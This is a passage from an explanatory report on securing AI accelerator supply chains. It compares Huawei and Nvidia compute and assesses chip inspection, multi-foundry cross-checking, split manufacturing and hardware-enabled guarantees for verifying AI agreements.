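The research group Epoch AI has estimated how far Huawei is behind. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators made in 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
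| Their total power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Chip compared | Ascend 950 | B300 |
| Peak 4-bit operations per second | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but their combined computing power is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Nvidia's chips offer about 3.4 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar. For work limited by how fast a chip can read its memory, Huawei's 950DT may offer equal value, since it has half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B300 at half the price. The gap is probably wider in practice than on paper because Huawei's software is less mature. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and badly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for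 training when they can get them.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates the computing power of a large Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units on its roofs in satellite images and used the amount of heat they could remove to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. They then inferred which chips were probably installed from estimates of Huawei's past sales. They concluded that about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 older 910B chips were running there by November 2026, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

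Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China, but it has only about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even at the top of the estimated range, it would have about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. The campus has cost an estimated $6.4 billion so far. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion.

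Horinger is not fully Chinese either. TechInsights found TSMC dies in its 910C chips, and their memory came from Samsung and SK hynix. Much of China's showcase for home-made computing may therefore run on Taiwanese and Korean silicon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, about 510,000 of which will depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

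Most of this gap comes from American export controls, which keep the best lithography machines out of China. As a result, SMIC's most advanced process in mass production fits only about half as many transistors per square millimeter as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's next GPU. A better measure of the policy's effect is the computing power China gives up when it turns down chips it could buy. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that three million imported Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The article argues for keeping those chips out of China, so it may stress the shortage, but its estimate is consistent with Epoch AI's. If China refused H200s on that scale for fear of backdoors, it would set back its computing power by at least two years.

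### Where home production falls short

A domestic fab removes a foreign government's most direct form of control. Taiwan's government still has some influence over TSMC's Arizona fab through the parent company, but it has no such influence over Intel's fabs there.

But even a domestic fab needs machines, chemicals and software from abroad. According to Blessing, the Dutch company ASML became the only source of lithography machines for the United States when it bought the American firm Silicon Valley Group in 2001. In *Witness Statement*, Porter (2021) told a House subcommittee that the industry depends on thousands of suppliers around the world. Foreign governments can restrict a domestic fab's access to these supplies, as they have done with fabs in China.

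Home production also does little about the threat from insiders, as Lewis pointed out. Vetting makes a disloyal engineer less likely, but one who works on a line reserved for military chips may be more dangerous because they know which chips are worth altering. The Defense Science Board itself noted that off-the-shelf parts carry less risk when the military can keep their destination secret. Secrecy gives some protection to an anonymous buyer of a few hundred processors, but not to the buyer of 100,000 accelerators for a known data center.

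The Pentagon's experience with IBM and GlobalFoundries is the best evidence on supply, and it is discouraging. Few countries have more than one company able to make leading-edge chips, so a policy of buying only at home can replace dependence on Taiwan with dependence on a single domestic supplier. If an earthquake or a bankruptcy stopped that supplier, the government would have to suspend either the policy or the projects that need the chips. A second domestic foundry would help, but it would need enough commercial orders to survive.

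Home production is more practical for security chips than for accelerators. A government might need only modest numbers of security chips, and an accredited fab could make them at 12 nm or above. An accelerator made at those nodes would be several generations out of date. A government could therefore make its security chips at home and buy its accelerators abroad, but it would then need other ways to protect itself against altered accelerators.

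Home production also gives other countries no reason to trust the chips. The US government provides or supervises the guards, clearances and audits at an accredited American fab. These may reassure the Pentagon, but they don't reassure Beijing and may make it more suspicious, because they show how closely the fab works with the American state. Washington has the same reason to distrust Huawei's chips. If the two governments ever agreed to limit their AI programs and used chips to monitor compliance, neither would accept a monitoring chip that the other had made alone. Most other countries have no advanced fab, so they would have to rely on a foreign one.

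## The case for inspecting chips instead of trusting foundries

The Defense Science Board argued for trusted fabs because it believed nobody could reliably find an alteration in a finished chip. If that belief is wrong, it matters much less who owns the fab or which government can give it orders, because a buyer could take some chips apart and compare them with the design. Two rival governments could each do this without relying on the other's guards and audits.

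Some of the strongest supporters of inspecting chips work on cryptocurrencies, whose users may have to trust secure hardware that strangers own and operate. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) lists what users of such hardware now trust without proof, including that the manufacturer followed the design and that nobody kept a copy of the key. Bellemare wants to replace trust in the manufacturer with open designs and microscope images. Flashbots takes a similar view, but both describe a research program, not a service that anyone can buy. In *The Naked Chip*, Levi and Aeppli (2022) make the boldest claim, that no hardware trojan can hide from a certain kind of X-ray scan.

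### From a chip to a comparison

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies how states could check one another's compliance with rules on AI. It divides chip inspection into two checks. One compares the chip with its layout, and the other compares the layout with the designer's netlist to make sure nobody added anything.

Inspectors run the first check on a random sample of chips, because it destroys every chip they examine. They remove the package and strip off the chip's layers one at a time, by grinding or etching. They photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope, which can show details of a few nanometers. The microscope shows only the exposed surface because, as Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* explains, its electrons don't travel far into the material. Software stitches the pictures together, aligns them with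 the layout file and looks for differences. It has to allow for some differences, because the foundry deliberately distorts the shapes on its masks.

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but inspecting only the lowest is much quicker than inspecting them all. Designers build most digital logic from standard cells, the ready-made circuits in the foundry's design kit, and the transistors in these cells all lie at the bottom of the chip. Inspectors can therefore remove the silicon from the back, photograph the lowest layer and check whether each cell is the one in the layout. This method would miss an attacker who changed only the wiring above.

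For the second check, engineers work out from the images which gates the chip contains and how the wires connect them. Chip companies already use such methods to study failures and gather evidence for patent disputes. Inspectors could instead rerun the design software to see whether it produces the same layout, but the software may not give the same result twice, and running it on a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned layout to its design code as an open research problem.

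### The Red Team vs. Blue Team study

The best public test of the first check is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, which Puschner, Moos and colleagues presented in 2023. Moos had designed several chips and had them manufactured, so the researchers had both the chips and the layout files. They could not alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. This is a fair substitute because an inspector sees the same mismatch whichever of the two has changed. The rest of the team then searched for the changes without knowing what or where they were.

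Moos made ten changes at random positions in each of four layouts. In four of each ten, the chip had a working logic cell where the altered file showed only filler, which occupies unused space. In the other six, the chip and the file had different logic cells. The 40 changes affected about 0.001 percent of the cells.

The searchers milled and etched away the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer. Their software found added cells by looking for vias, small vertical metal connections that logic cells have and filler lacks. It found replaced cells by comparing each cell with a reference picture of its type.

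| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Overall detection rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

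The team found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The software raised 517 false alarms, a small number among 3.4 million cells, but someone has to check them. On the 28 nm chip, only seven of the 367 alarms were real, so a person would have to look at about 52 suspicious cells for every genuine change. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. At 28 nm, a single hair can hide a whole row of cells, so a clean room would help.

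For chips at 40 nm and above, these results are good evidence against the Defense Science Board's pessimism. A small academic team found changes to a handful of cells among hundreds of thousands, with only a few days of imaging per chip. But Moos placed the changes at random, and a real attacker would choose the ones hardest to see.

### Cells that look alike

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same images to find out why the 28 nm chip was harder to inspect. A better microscope would solve the problem if the images were at fault, but it might not if the cells themselves looked too similar.

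Dorschel and colleagues reduced each type of cell to a pattern of via positions, combining up to 50 copies to remove noise. They found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 at 28 nm and from 136 to 30 at 90 nm. They rose slightly at 40 nm and jumped from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nm, where the software mistook bright flaws in the images for vias. The older method did well on those images, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both.

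They also found that each of the four cell libraries contains pairs of cells that do different things but look the same, or almost the same, from the back. Sharper pictures of the same kind would not solve this problem. In most pairs, one cell outputs a 1 where the other outputs a 0. By the via measure, five pairs in the 28 nm library are identical, as are one pair at 90 nm and one at 40 nm. An attacker who swapped such cells would probably escape this kind of inspection. Special microscope techniques that show how the silicon was treated could expose some swaps, but they would be expensive to use across a whole chip.

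Designers can deal with this before manufacture. Dorschel and colleagues set their design software to avoid the nine troublesome cell types in the 28 nm library, and the resulting circuit was only 0.013 percent larger and used only 0.022 percent more power. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer look like anything in the design. The inspector therefore depends on the designer's help, which may not be available for a chip already on sale.

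Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse at smaller nodes. On their scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between cells was 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.5 at 28 nm. A single 28 nm library is weak evidence for a trend, and 28 nm is far from the 4 nm and 3 nm processes used for accelerators. Most of the published images of newer chips in the sources here come from X-ray research that measured how much detail scientists can see but did not test how many hidden changes they can find.

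### X-rays and infrared light

X-rays pass through a chip, so in principle they can show every layer without destroying the chip. No X-ray lens can focus finely enough to show the smallest structures, so researchers use a method called ptychography. They move the chip through a beam in tiny steps, so the illuminated spots overlap, and record how the X-rays scatter at each spot. A computer combines these patterns into an image, and combines images from many angles into a three-dimensional one.

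The Swiss team at the Paul Scherrer Institute reached an X-ray imaging resolution of 15 nm in 2017 and a world record of 4 nm in 2024. For the 2024 image, the team used an ion beam to cut a fragment less than 5 micrometers across from a commercial 7 nm chip. This preparation destroyed the chip, although the X-rays did not destroy the fragment. Laminography, a related method that Levi and Aeppli praise, works on flat chips without cutting out a fragment. The institute reports a resolution of 18.9 nm for it on a 16 nm chip.

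Node names make these resolutions hard to judge because they don't give the actual spacing of a chip's features. On a 2 nm process, according to Flashbots, the gates repeat every 45 nm and the finest wires every 20 nm. A resolution of 4 nm is enough to separate those wires, but 18.9 nm is not. Levi and Aeppli's claim is therefore too strong for the newest chips, at least at a resolution of 18.9 nm.

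Speed is a bigger obstacle. The Swiss instrument captured about 14,000 of its 4 nm points per second, so it would need more than 20,000 years to scan a slice one micrometer thick across an 800 mm² accelerator die. The same team accepts in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) that such methods are too slow for large-scale inspection, and is trying to speed them up by exploiting the regular structure of chips. In late 2026, *BeST* described a new way to reconstruct such images and tested it on one region of a 40 nm microcontroller that had been thinned beforehand.

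The sharpest images also require a synchrotron, a building-sized machine that produces very intense X-rays. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports that commercial laboratory machines typically reach a resolution of only 300 nm to 1 micrometer, and that chipmakers have no great option for fast, non-destructive imaging below 500 nm in their own laboratories.

Infrared inspection is much cheaper. Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so a camera can photograph the transistor layer through the back of a chip and show where transistors are densely packed and where there are none. The images don't show individual transistors or the wiring above them. The light has a wavelength of about one micrometer or more, which limits an ordinary lens to details of roughly half a micrometer.

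Flashbots hopes to combine this method with other tests, so that any trojan the other tests miss has to be large. Electrical tests may catch a trojan that is always active. A trojan activated by a secret 64-bit number needs a circuit of more than 400 transistors to recognize that number. But advanced chips pack over 100 million transistors into a square millimeter, so 400 would fit into a square two micrometers wide, about four times the width of the smallest detail the camera can show. How well the method works on newer processes is not yet known. The method also needs the back of the chip to be exposed, which rules out some common protections against tampering.

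### How many chips to inspect

Since the most reliable methods destroy the chip, a buyer can inspect only a sample. Suppose inspectors pick each chip with probability $p$, and $n$ of the chips are bad. One bad chip escapes the sample with probability $1-p$, and all of them escape with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of sampling at least one bad chip is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose fitting AI chips with a security chip that could prove to other countries how owners use the AI chips. They suggest that inspectors sample about one in 1,000 devices, test those extensively, and take detailed images of at least some of them.

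Inspectors may also miss a trojan in a chip they examine. If they recognize a bad chip with probability $d$, the formula becomes $1-(1-pd)^n$. The table uses $p = 1/1000$. The 70 percent column matches the overall detection rate in the 2023 study at 28 nm, and the 50 percent column matches its rate for replaced cells.

| Bad chips | Inspectors recognize every one | They recognize 70% | They recognize 50% |
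|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 50% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 88% | 78% |

Even these reduced figures may be too optimistic, because they assume that each bad chip gives inspectors an independent chance to find the trojan. If all the bad chips contain the same swap between two identical-looking cells, inspectors who miss it once will miss it every time. If there is a 50 percent chance that their method can reveal the trojan at all, their chance of catching 3,000 bad chips is half of 95 percent, or about 48 percent, and sampling more chips cannot raise it above 50 percent.

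Sampling works best against widespread tampering. If someone alters a mask used for 100,000 chips, the sample will almost certainly include a bad one. But Aarne and Petrie note that a thief might need only one compromised device to steal a powerful AI model. Even if ten chips were bad, inspectors would have to destroy about 26 percent of all the chips to have a 95 percent chance of sampling at least one of them.

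Aarne and Petrie also propose assigning finished devices to customers at random, so that an attacker can't direct an altered one to a chosen target. If the target buys 1 percent of the output, the attacker has to alter about 100 devices for one to reach it on average. That raises the chance that the inspected sample includes an altered device from 0.1 to 10 percent.

The chips would be a small part of the cost. For an order of 100,000 accelerators at $40,000 each, inspecting one in 1,000 would destroy 100 chips, or $4 million of a $4 billion order. The imaging is much harder. Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to image a little under one square millimeter of the 28 nm chip. At that rate, one microscope would need more than three years to image a single layer of a 750 mm² accelerator die, and over 300 years to do the same for all 100 samples. The finer features of a 4 nm chip would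 take longer still.

At the lower rate that Dorschel and colleagues achieved for replaced cells at 28 nm, a billion cells would also produce about 62,000 false alarms.

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to save time. Inspectors could strip different copies of a chip down to different layers and photograph them all at once, or use microscopes with many electron beams. Both would need more equipment, and the first would also destroy more chips. Inspectors could also examine only the part that matters most, such as the security block. A block of about one square millimeter is roughly the size of the chips in the 2023 study, so a few days per layer might be enough.

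### The reference and the designer

Inspectors also need the chip's layout, because comparing chips with one another can reveal a chip that differs from the rest but not a trojan that is in every chip. Foundries' secrecy agreements keep the layout from outsiders unless the process has an open design kit. Flashbots suggests that a foundry could show the layout to a committee of checkers, who would publish their verdict but not the layout itself. Everyone else would then have to trust a committee that the foundry had chosen.

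Destructive inspection also provides weak evidence to anyone who didn't witness it. Flashbots points out that pictures of a dismantled chip are hard to link to that chip, so a dishonest inspector could frame an honest manufacturer.

Both studies of the 90 to 28 nm chips assume that the original design can be trusted. That is reasonable when Nvidia checks TSMC's work. But a buyer who distrusts the designer, such as a Chinese buyer who suspects Nvidia, learns much less from the same inspection, because any backdoor that Nvidia designed would be in the layout too.

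Baker and colleagues conclude that such a buyer would have to examine the design as well as the silicon. The buyer would also need a way to cancel the designer's keys, because whoever holds them can normally approve new firmware. Malicious firmware could give a false report about itself when the chip starts, so inspectors might have to photograph the memory that stores it. The designer could also misstate the chip's speed, which would matter under a treaty limiting computing power. Inspectors could estimate the true speed by comparing the chip with a known one, or calculate it more exactly from scans of the circuit and measurements of its clock.

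Baker and colleagues think these problems may be solvable. They suggest formal verification, among other methods, which means proving mathematically that a design does what its specification requires. This takes a lot of work for complex hardware, so it suits a small security block better than a whole accelerator. But even a flawless security block could be a decoy, so inspectors would still have to confirm that it actually works with the rest of the chip.

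## The case for cross-checking chips from several foundries

Besides vetting foundries and inspecting chips, engineers can design a system to work even if some of its chips are bad. Aircraft engineers already do this for accidental faults. According to *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cerulli and colleagues, 2017), the Boeing 777's main flight computer runs each calculation on three processors and takes the majority answer. Some security researchers want to guard against dishonest foundries in the same way, by combining chips from several foundries so that an attacker would have to compromise more than one foundry to falsify a result or steal a key.

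### Processors that vote

In *SAFER PATH*, Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby applied this idea to ordinary processors. They worked for the defense research organization of Australia, whose military had to buy commercial processors that might contain trojans. In their design, the same program runs on three processors that follow one specification but come from different design companies and different factories. Whenever the program reads or writes memory, a small voting circuit compares the three requests and passes on any request that at least two processors make. If all three differ, it blocks them and resets the processors.

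Their prototype had 30 processors in ten groups of three. The program still ran correctly when the researchers made one processor in a group misbehave, but the wrong request went through when they altered two in the same way. Voting did not slow the program, but it required three times as many processors and more power. All 30 processors were identical copies on one reconfigurable chip, so the experiment tested the voting circuit but not the assumption that separate manufacturers would be independent.

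Voting protects results better than it protects secrets, because every processor in a group receives the same data. A single trojan could leak an encryption key by a route that the voting circuit doesn't control, such as radio emissions. Beaumont and colleagues reduced this risk by moving the program from group to group, so that no processor handled more than 32 consecutive bits of the key. The program then ran 2.3 times slower. The owner also has to trust the voting circuit. For one group of three, it needed about a seventh as much logic as a single processor, which makes it easier to inspect or to make in a trusted fab.

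### Myst

Mavroudis and colleagues built a prototype, Myst, that protects secrets more thoroughly. It is a hardware security module, a device that stores keys and uses them to decrypt messages or sign documents. Myst has 120 smart-card chips on one circuit board, in 40 groups of three. The three chips in a group come from different manufacturers, and each holds only a share of the group's private key.

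The design assumes an attacker who has put trojans in some of the chips and can make those chips cooperate or stop working. The attacker also controls the wires between the chips and the controller that directs traffic among them. The design requires at least one chip in each group to be uncompromised or, failing that, that the attackers who compromised the chips are not all working together. The owner still has to trust the software on the chips and the person who selects the chips and sets up the system.

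To create a key, each chip $i$ picks a secret random number $x_i$ and computes $Y_i = x_iG$, where $G$ is a public point on an elliptic curve. Computing $Y_i$ from $x_i$ is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards. Each chip then sends the others a hash of its $Y_i$, a kind of fingerprint that commits it to that value. Once all the hashes have arrived, the chips reveal their $Y_i$ and check them against the hashes. The group's public key is

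$$Y = Y_1+Y_2+Y_3 = (x_1+x_2+x_3)G.$$

The private key is $x_1+x_2+x_3$, a sum that no chip ever calculates. Without the hashes, a compromised chip that received the other two values first could set its own to produce a public key whose private key the attacker already knew.

To encrypt a message $m$, encoded as a point on the curve, a sender picks a random number $r$ and sends $C_1 = rG$ and $C_2 = m + rY$. Each chip multiplies $C_1$ by its own share and returns the result to the user's computer. The computer subtracts all three results from $C_2$:

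$$C_2 - (x_1+x_2+x_3)C_1 = m + rY - rY = m.$$

The computer recovers the message without learning any of the shares, and no chip sees the message.

Signing works in a similar way. Each chip supplies a one-time random point $R_i = r_iG$ in advance, and the computer adds the three points to get $R$. The chips then calculate a number $e$ from $R$ and the document, and each returns $s_i = r_i - x_ie$. The signature consists of $e$ and $s$, the sum of the three replies. Anyone can check it by computing $sG + eY$, which should equal $R$, and confirming that $R$ and the document give $e$. Two dishonest chips can't forge a signature without the third. But someone who takes over an authorized computer can still ask Myst to sign false documents, though they can't extract the key.

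Splitting the key adds little time, because the chips work in parallel. Decryption took 119 milliseconds, less than 1 percent longer than on a single chip, and signing took about 517 milliseconds regardless of the number of chips. Creating a key took 303 milliseconds longer with three chips than with one. With all 40 groups working, Myst could perform 315 decryptions or 77 signatures per second. That is fast enough to sign firmware updates, but smart-card chips could not keep up with the calculations of an AI accelerator.

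Mavroudis and colleagues estimate the protection with the formula

$$\Pr[\text{secure}] = 1 - \Pr[\text{error}]^k,$$

where $k$ is the number of foundries and $\Pr[\text{error}]$ is the chance that any one of them supplies a compromised chip. Each extra foundry adds about the same cost, but multiplies the remaining risk by $\Pr[\text{error}]$. At 5 percent, for example, each one cuts the risk by a factor of 20. The formula holds only if the foundries are independent, and Mavroudis and colleagues concede that there is no accepted way to measure $\Pr[\text{error}]$.

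The formula also leaves out sabotage. All three chips in a group have to take part in every operation, so any one manufacturer can stop the group. The other 39 groups protect Myst only against ordinary wear, because they contain chips from the same three manufacturers. Mavroudis and colleagues accept this because an owner can notice and replace a chip that stops, but may never notice one that leaks. An owner who worried more about stoppages could use a threshold scheme, in which any two of the three shares are enough. Myst would then keep working if one chip stopped, but two compromised chips could reconstruct the key.

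### Trojan-resilient circuits

Myst needs a complete honest chip in each group, unless its attackers are rivals. Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert (2016) showed in *Private Circuits III* how to rely instead on only a small trusted circuit, called the master.

The master splits each input into three shares that look like random numbers. It sends them to three untrusted circuits, which compute the answer together without learning the input. An attacker can't activate a trojan with a secret code, because the code never reaches it intact. The trojan could instead be a time bomb that goes off after a certain number of uses. To deal with this, the buyer first tests the circuits a secret, random number of times, up to $t$, and then uses them only $n$ times. Test inputs look like real ones, so the designer of the time bomb has to guess when testing will end.

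Several groups of three do the same calculation, and the master takes the majority answer. With $\lambda$ groups, the chance of a wrong answer is at most

$$\left(\frac{4n}{t}\right)^{\lceil \lambda/2 \rceil}.$$

The exponent is half the number of groups, rounded up, because about half of them would have to go wrong at the same time.

In *Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers* (2018), Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues built one group and its master from four commercial reconfigurable chips. The parts cost $120, and the system encrypted data with AES, a standard cipher, at 2.3 million bits per second. The researchers estimated that a system with 13 groups would cost $640. After seven days of testing, it could encrypt a billion bits with at most a $2^{-89}$ chance of a wrong output.

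The testing is a heavy burden, because the formula requires the maximum number of tests to be about 27,000 times the number of real uses. The seven-day estimate also appears to assume links between the chips about 20 times faster than the prototype's. At those link speeds, the system would encrypt a billion bits in about 22 seconds, and the guarantee would then run out. A buyer who needed continuous encryption would have to keep testing replacements. Dziembowski and colleagues corrected the statement of their first theorem in 2020, after Bronchain and colleagues had published, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

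In return, the buyer has to trust very little hardware. The master needs only a few hundred logic gates, about a tenth as many as the smallest published AES circuits. One manufacturer could make all the untrusted chips, so this method doesn't need several competing foundries. It also prevents a trojan from stopping the system during the $n$ uses, which Myst does not. But it covers only trojans that use a chip's normal inputs and outputs, so it would miss one that leaked secrets through power use or radio signals.

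Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues, in *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography*, describe a simpler scheme with a weaker guarantee. The master gives the same input to several unmodified copies of a circuit and checks that their outputs match. They proved that with 12 copies, each tested up to $T$ times, the master would very probably catch trojans that falsified much more than one output in $T$. They conjecture that two copies would be enough. The scheme could work with existing chips, but only if the inputs are independent and the circuit doesn't change its behavior with use. It is also risky for circuits that hold keys, because a trojan could leak a key through a few wrong outputs.

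### Split manufacturing

Two foundries can also each make part of the same chip, a method called split manufacturing that the Potomac Institute preferred for the Pentagon. The first foundry makes only the transistors and the lowest wiring, so it has more trouble copying the design or choosing where to put a trojan.

*A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) traces the idea to a proposal Carnegie Mellon and Stanford made to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, around 2006. IARPA, the equivalent agency for US intelligence, later sponsored much of the research. Test chips had almost no manufacturing faults and lost about 5 percent in performance.

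The protection depends on how well the first foundry can guess the missing wires. Design software places connected cells close together to save space, so an attacker can join each loose end to the nearest plausible partner. An early attack of this kind recovered 96 percent of the missing connections in circuits of up to about 3,500 gates. On a circuit with 847,000 gates, the best of several related attacks got only about 5 percent right. But another attack, which treats the missing wires as a logic puzzle, reproduced the exact function of a circuit with 94,000 gates. Perez and Pagliarini consider the security of plain split manufacturing unsettled, and note that it fails if someone leaks the netlist from the design company. Mavroudis and colleagues add that one published type of trojan, built from analog circuits, can evade split manufacturing.

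Foundries don't offer split manufacturing as a normal service. Their processes have to be compatible where the wiring meets, and the companies have to be willing to work together. Split manufacturing also makes supply less secure, because both foundries have to deliver before the buyer has a working chip. And it isn't a cross-check, because neither foundry makes a complete chip to compare with the other's.

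Chiplets, small dies that a packager joins into one processor, may make the idea more practical. In *2.5D Root of Trust*, Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) propose buying chiplets from untrusted foundries and making the interposer that connects them in a trusted domestic fab. The interposer could use an old 65 or 90 nm process. It would hide how the chiplets connect and contain circuits that stop any chiplet from reading or changing memory without permission. On a 64-core processor design, these checks reduced performance by about 4 percent. They would limit what data an altered chiplet could read or overwrite, but would not detect errors in the chiplet's own arithmetic.

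### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A small security chip is much cheaper to duplicate than the large accelerator beside it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that could take advantage of this difference in cost. Its flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would put an accelerator and a security chip together in a tamper-resistant enclosure. A state could use them, for example, to prove to its rivals that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing power, without revealing the model.

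In the strongest version, everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through the security chip, which Petrie and colleagues call a guarantee processor. The chip can record what the accelerator does, encrypt the data that leaves, and sign statements about the work. Security chips in many machines can combine their records into a single claim about a whole training run. They could also enforce rules by blocking forbidden work. Depending on the agreement, the chip's owner or a group of states might be able to change those rules.

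The enclosure protects both chips from anyone who has physical access to them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests embedding a fine mesh of conductors in its walls. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical resistance, which triggers a circuit that erases the keys and can destroy the accelerator with a surge of voltage. The enclosure has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per accelerator without leaving a way in for an attacker's tools. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures. In April 2025, a prototype could measure an accelerator's power use, but the complete system was still a proposal.

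This design reduces the other states' need to trust the accelerator, but they have to trust the security chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest inspecting random samples, publishing the security chip's design, and using reconfigurable chips, whose regular structure might make alterations easier to spot. Another option is to put security chips from different manufacturers in each device, run the same instructions on all of them and compare their outputs inside the enclosure.

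Aarne and Petrie describe a version for two rival blocs. Each bloc designs and makes its own security chip to a common specification, and the data passes through both chips. If their outputs differ, the device locks. If the American chip had a backdoor that made it approve a forbidden training run, the Chinese chip would still block the run. Other countries could trust the device too, as long as they believed the two blocs would not conspire. Aarne and Petrie suggest the duplication might raise the cost of the security measures from about 5 percent of the accelerator's cost to 10 percent.

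Both blocs would still have to trust the circuit that compares the outputs. The master circuit in Bronchain and colleagues' design suggests that such a circuit could be small enough for each side to inspect, though both would also want to watch it being made. Aarne and Petrie propose protecting it with two nested enclosures, one made by each bloc.

Petrie and Aarne warn that using several manufacturers may make it easier for one compromised security chip to sabotage the accelerator. The danger is greatest when two chips must agree, because either can lock the device by deliberately giving a wrong answer. With three chips, the device can follow the two that agree and keep working. The disagreement also shows which chip to investigate, which it can't do when there are only two.

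Comparing chips' outputs doesn't keep a signing key secret. If each security chip holds a copy, any one manufacturer could leak it. Myst's method would work better here, because each chip would hold only a share of the key and none could sign alone.

### A worked example

Suppose each foundry has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, independently of the others. Nobody knows the true figure, but this one is enough to compare the designs.

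A buyer with one foundry has a 5 percent chance that all its chips are bad. Splitting orders between two foundries raises the chance that at least some chips are bad to $1-0.95^2$, or 9.75 percent, but lowers the chance that all of them are bad to $0.05^2$, or 0.25 percent.

If the buyer pairs the chips and requires each pair to agree, a wrong result can pass unnoticed only when both foundries are compromised, which has a chance of 0.25 percent. But either foundry can halt the system, and the chance that at least one of them is compromised is 9.75 percent. With three foundries and a majority vote, an attacker needs at least two of them:

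$$3(0.05^2)(0.95)+0.05^3 = 0.725\%.$$

The same reasoning applies to keys. If three chips each hold a complete copy of a key, any one of them can leak it, so the risk of exposure is $1-0.95^3$, or 14.3 percent. If the key is split so that all three shares are needed, the risk is $0.05^3$, or 0.0125 percent.

| Arrangement | Chance that compromised foundries can falsify results or expose the key | Chance that they can stop the system |
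|---|---|---|
| One foundry | 5% | 5% |
| Two foundries, each chip working alone | 9.75% for some chips, 0.25% for all | 9.75% for some chips, 0.25% for all |
| Two chips that must agree | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Three chips that vote | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| Key copied to three chips | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| Key split, all three shares needed | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| Key split, any two shares enough | 0.725% | 0.725% |

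Copying a key to three chips makes it harder to lose but easier to steal, and splitting it among them so that all three shares are needed does the opposite. Requiring any two of the three shares is a compromise, and in this example it is about seven times safer than a single foundry against both theft and loss.

The figures for undetected wrong results are upper limits, because two compromised foundries would also have to produce the same wrong answer at the same moment. If China had compromised one and the United States the other, the two foundries' chips would probably disagree, and the system would stop. But all the figures assume that foundries are compromised independently. A common cause, such as corrupted design software used for all the chips, could make the figures much worse.

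### Why a second source is not a cross-check

A cloud company that bought half its accelerators from TSMC and half from Samsung could still get chips from Samsung if TSMC stopped delivering. But if each task ran on only one chip, nobody would compare results from the two foundries' chips. An altered Samsung chip could give wrong results for years, even if TSMC were honest. The company would be better protected against a blockade of Taiwan but more exposed to tampering with some of its chips, as in the second row of the table.

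To cross-check, the company would have to run each important task on both kinds of chip and compare the results. This would double the hardware needed for those tasks. It would also make the company depend on both foundries, since losing either would end the comparisons.

The company could use the same accelerators for both purposes, comparing results in normal conditions and running tasks unchecked in an emergency. But an attacker who had compromised TSMC's chips would then have a reason to cause an emergency at Samsung, which would remove the check on TSMC's chips. To keep checking after losing a supplier, the company would need at least three foundries. If one dropped out, the company could still compare results from the other two foundries' chips, although either foundry could then halt the work.

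## The case for shared control by several countries

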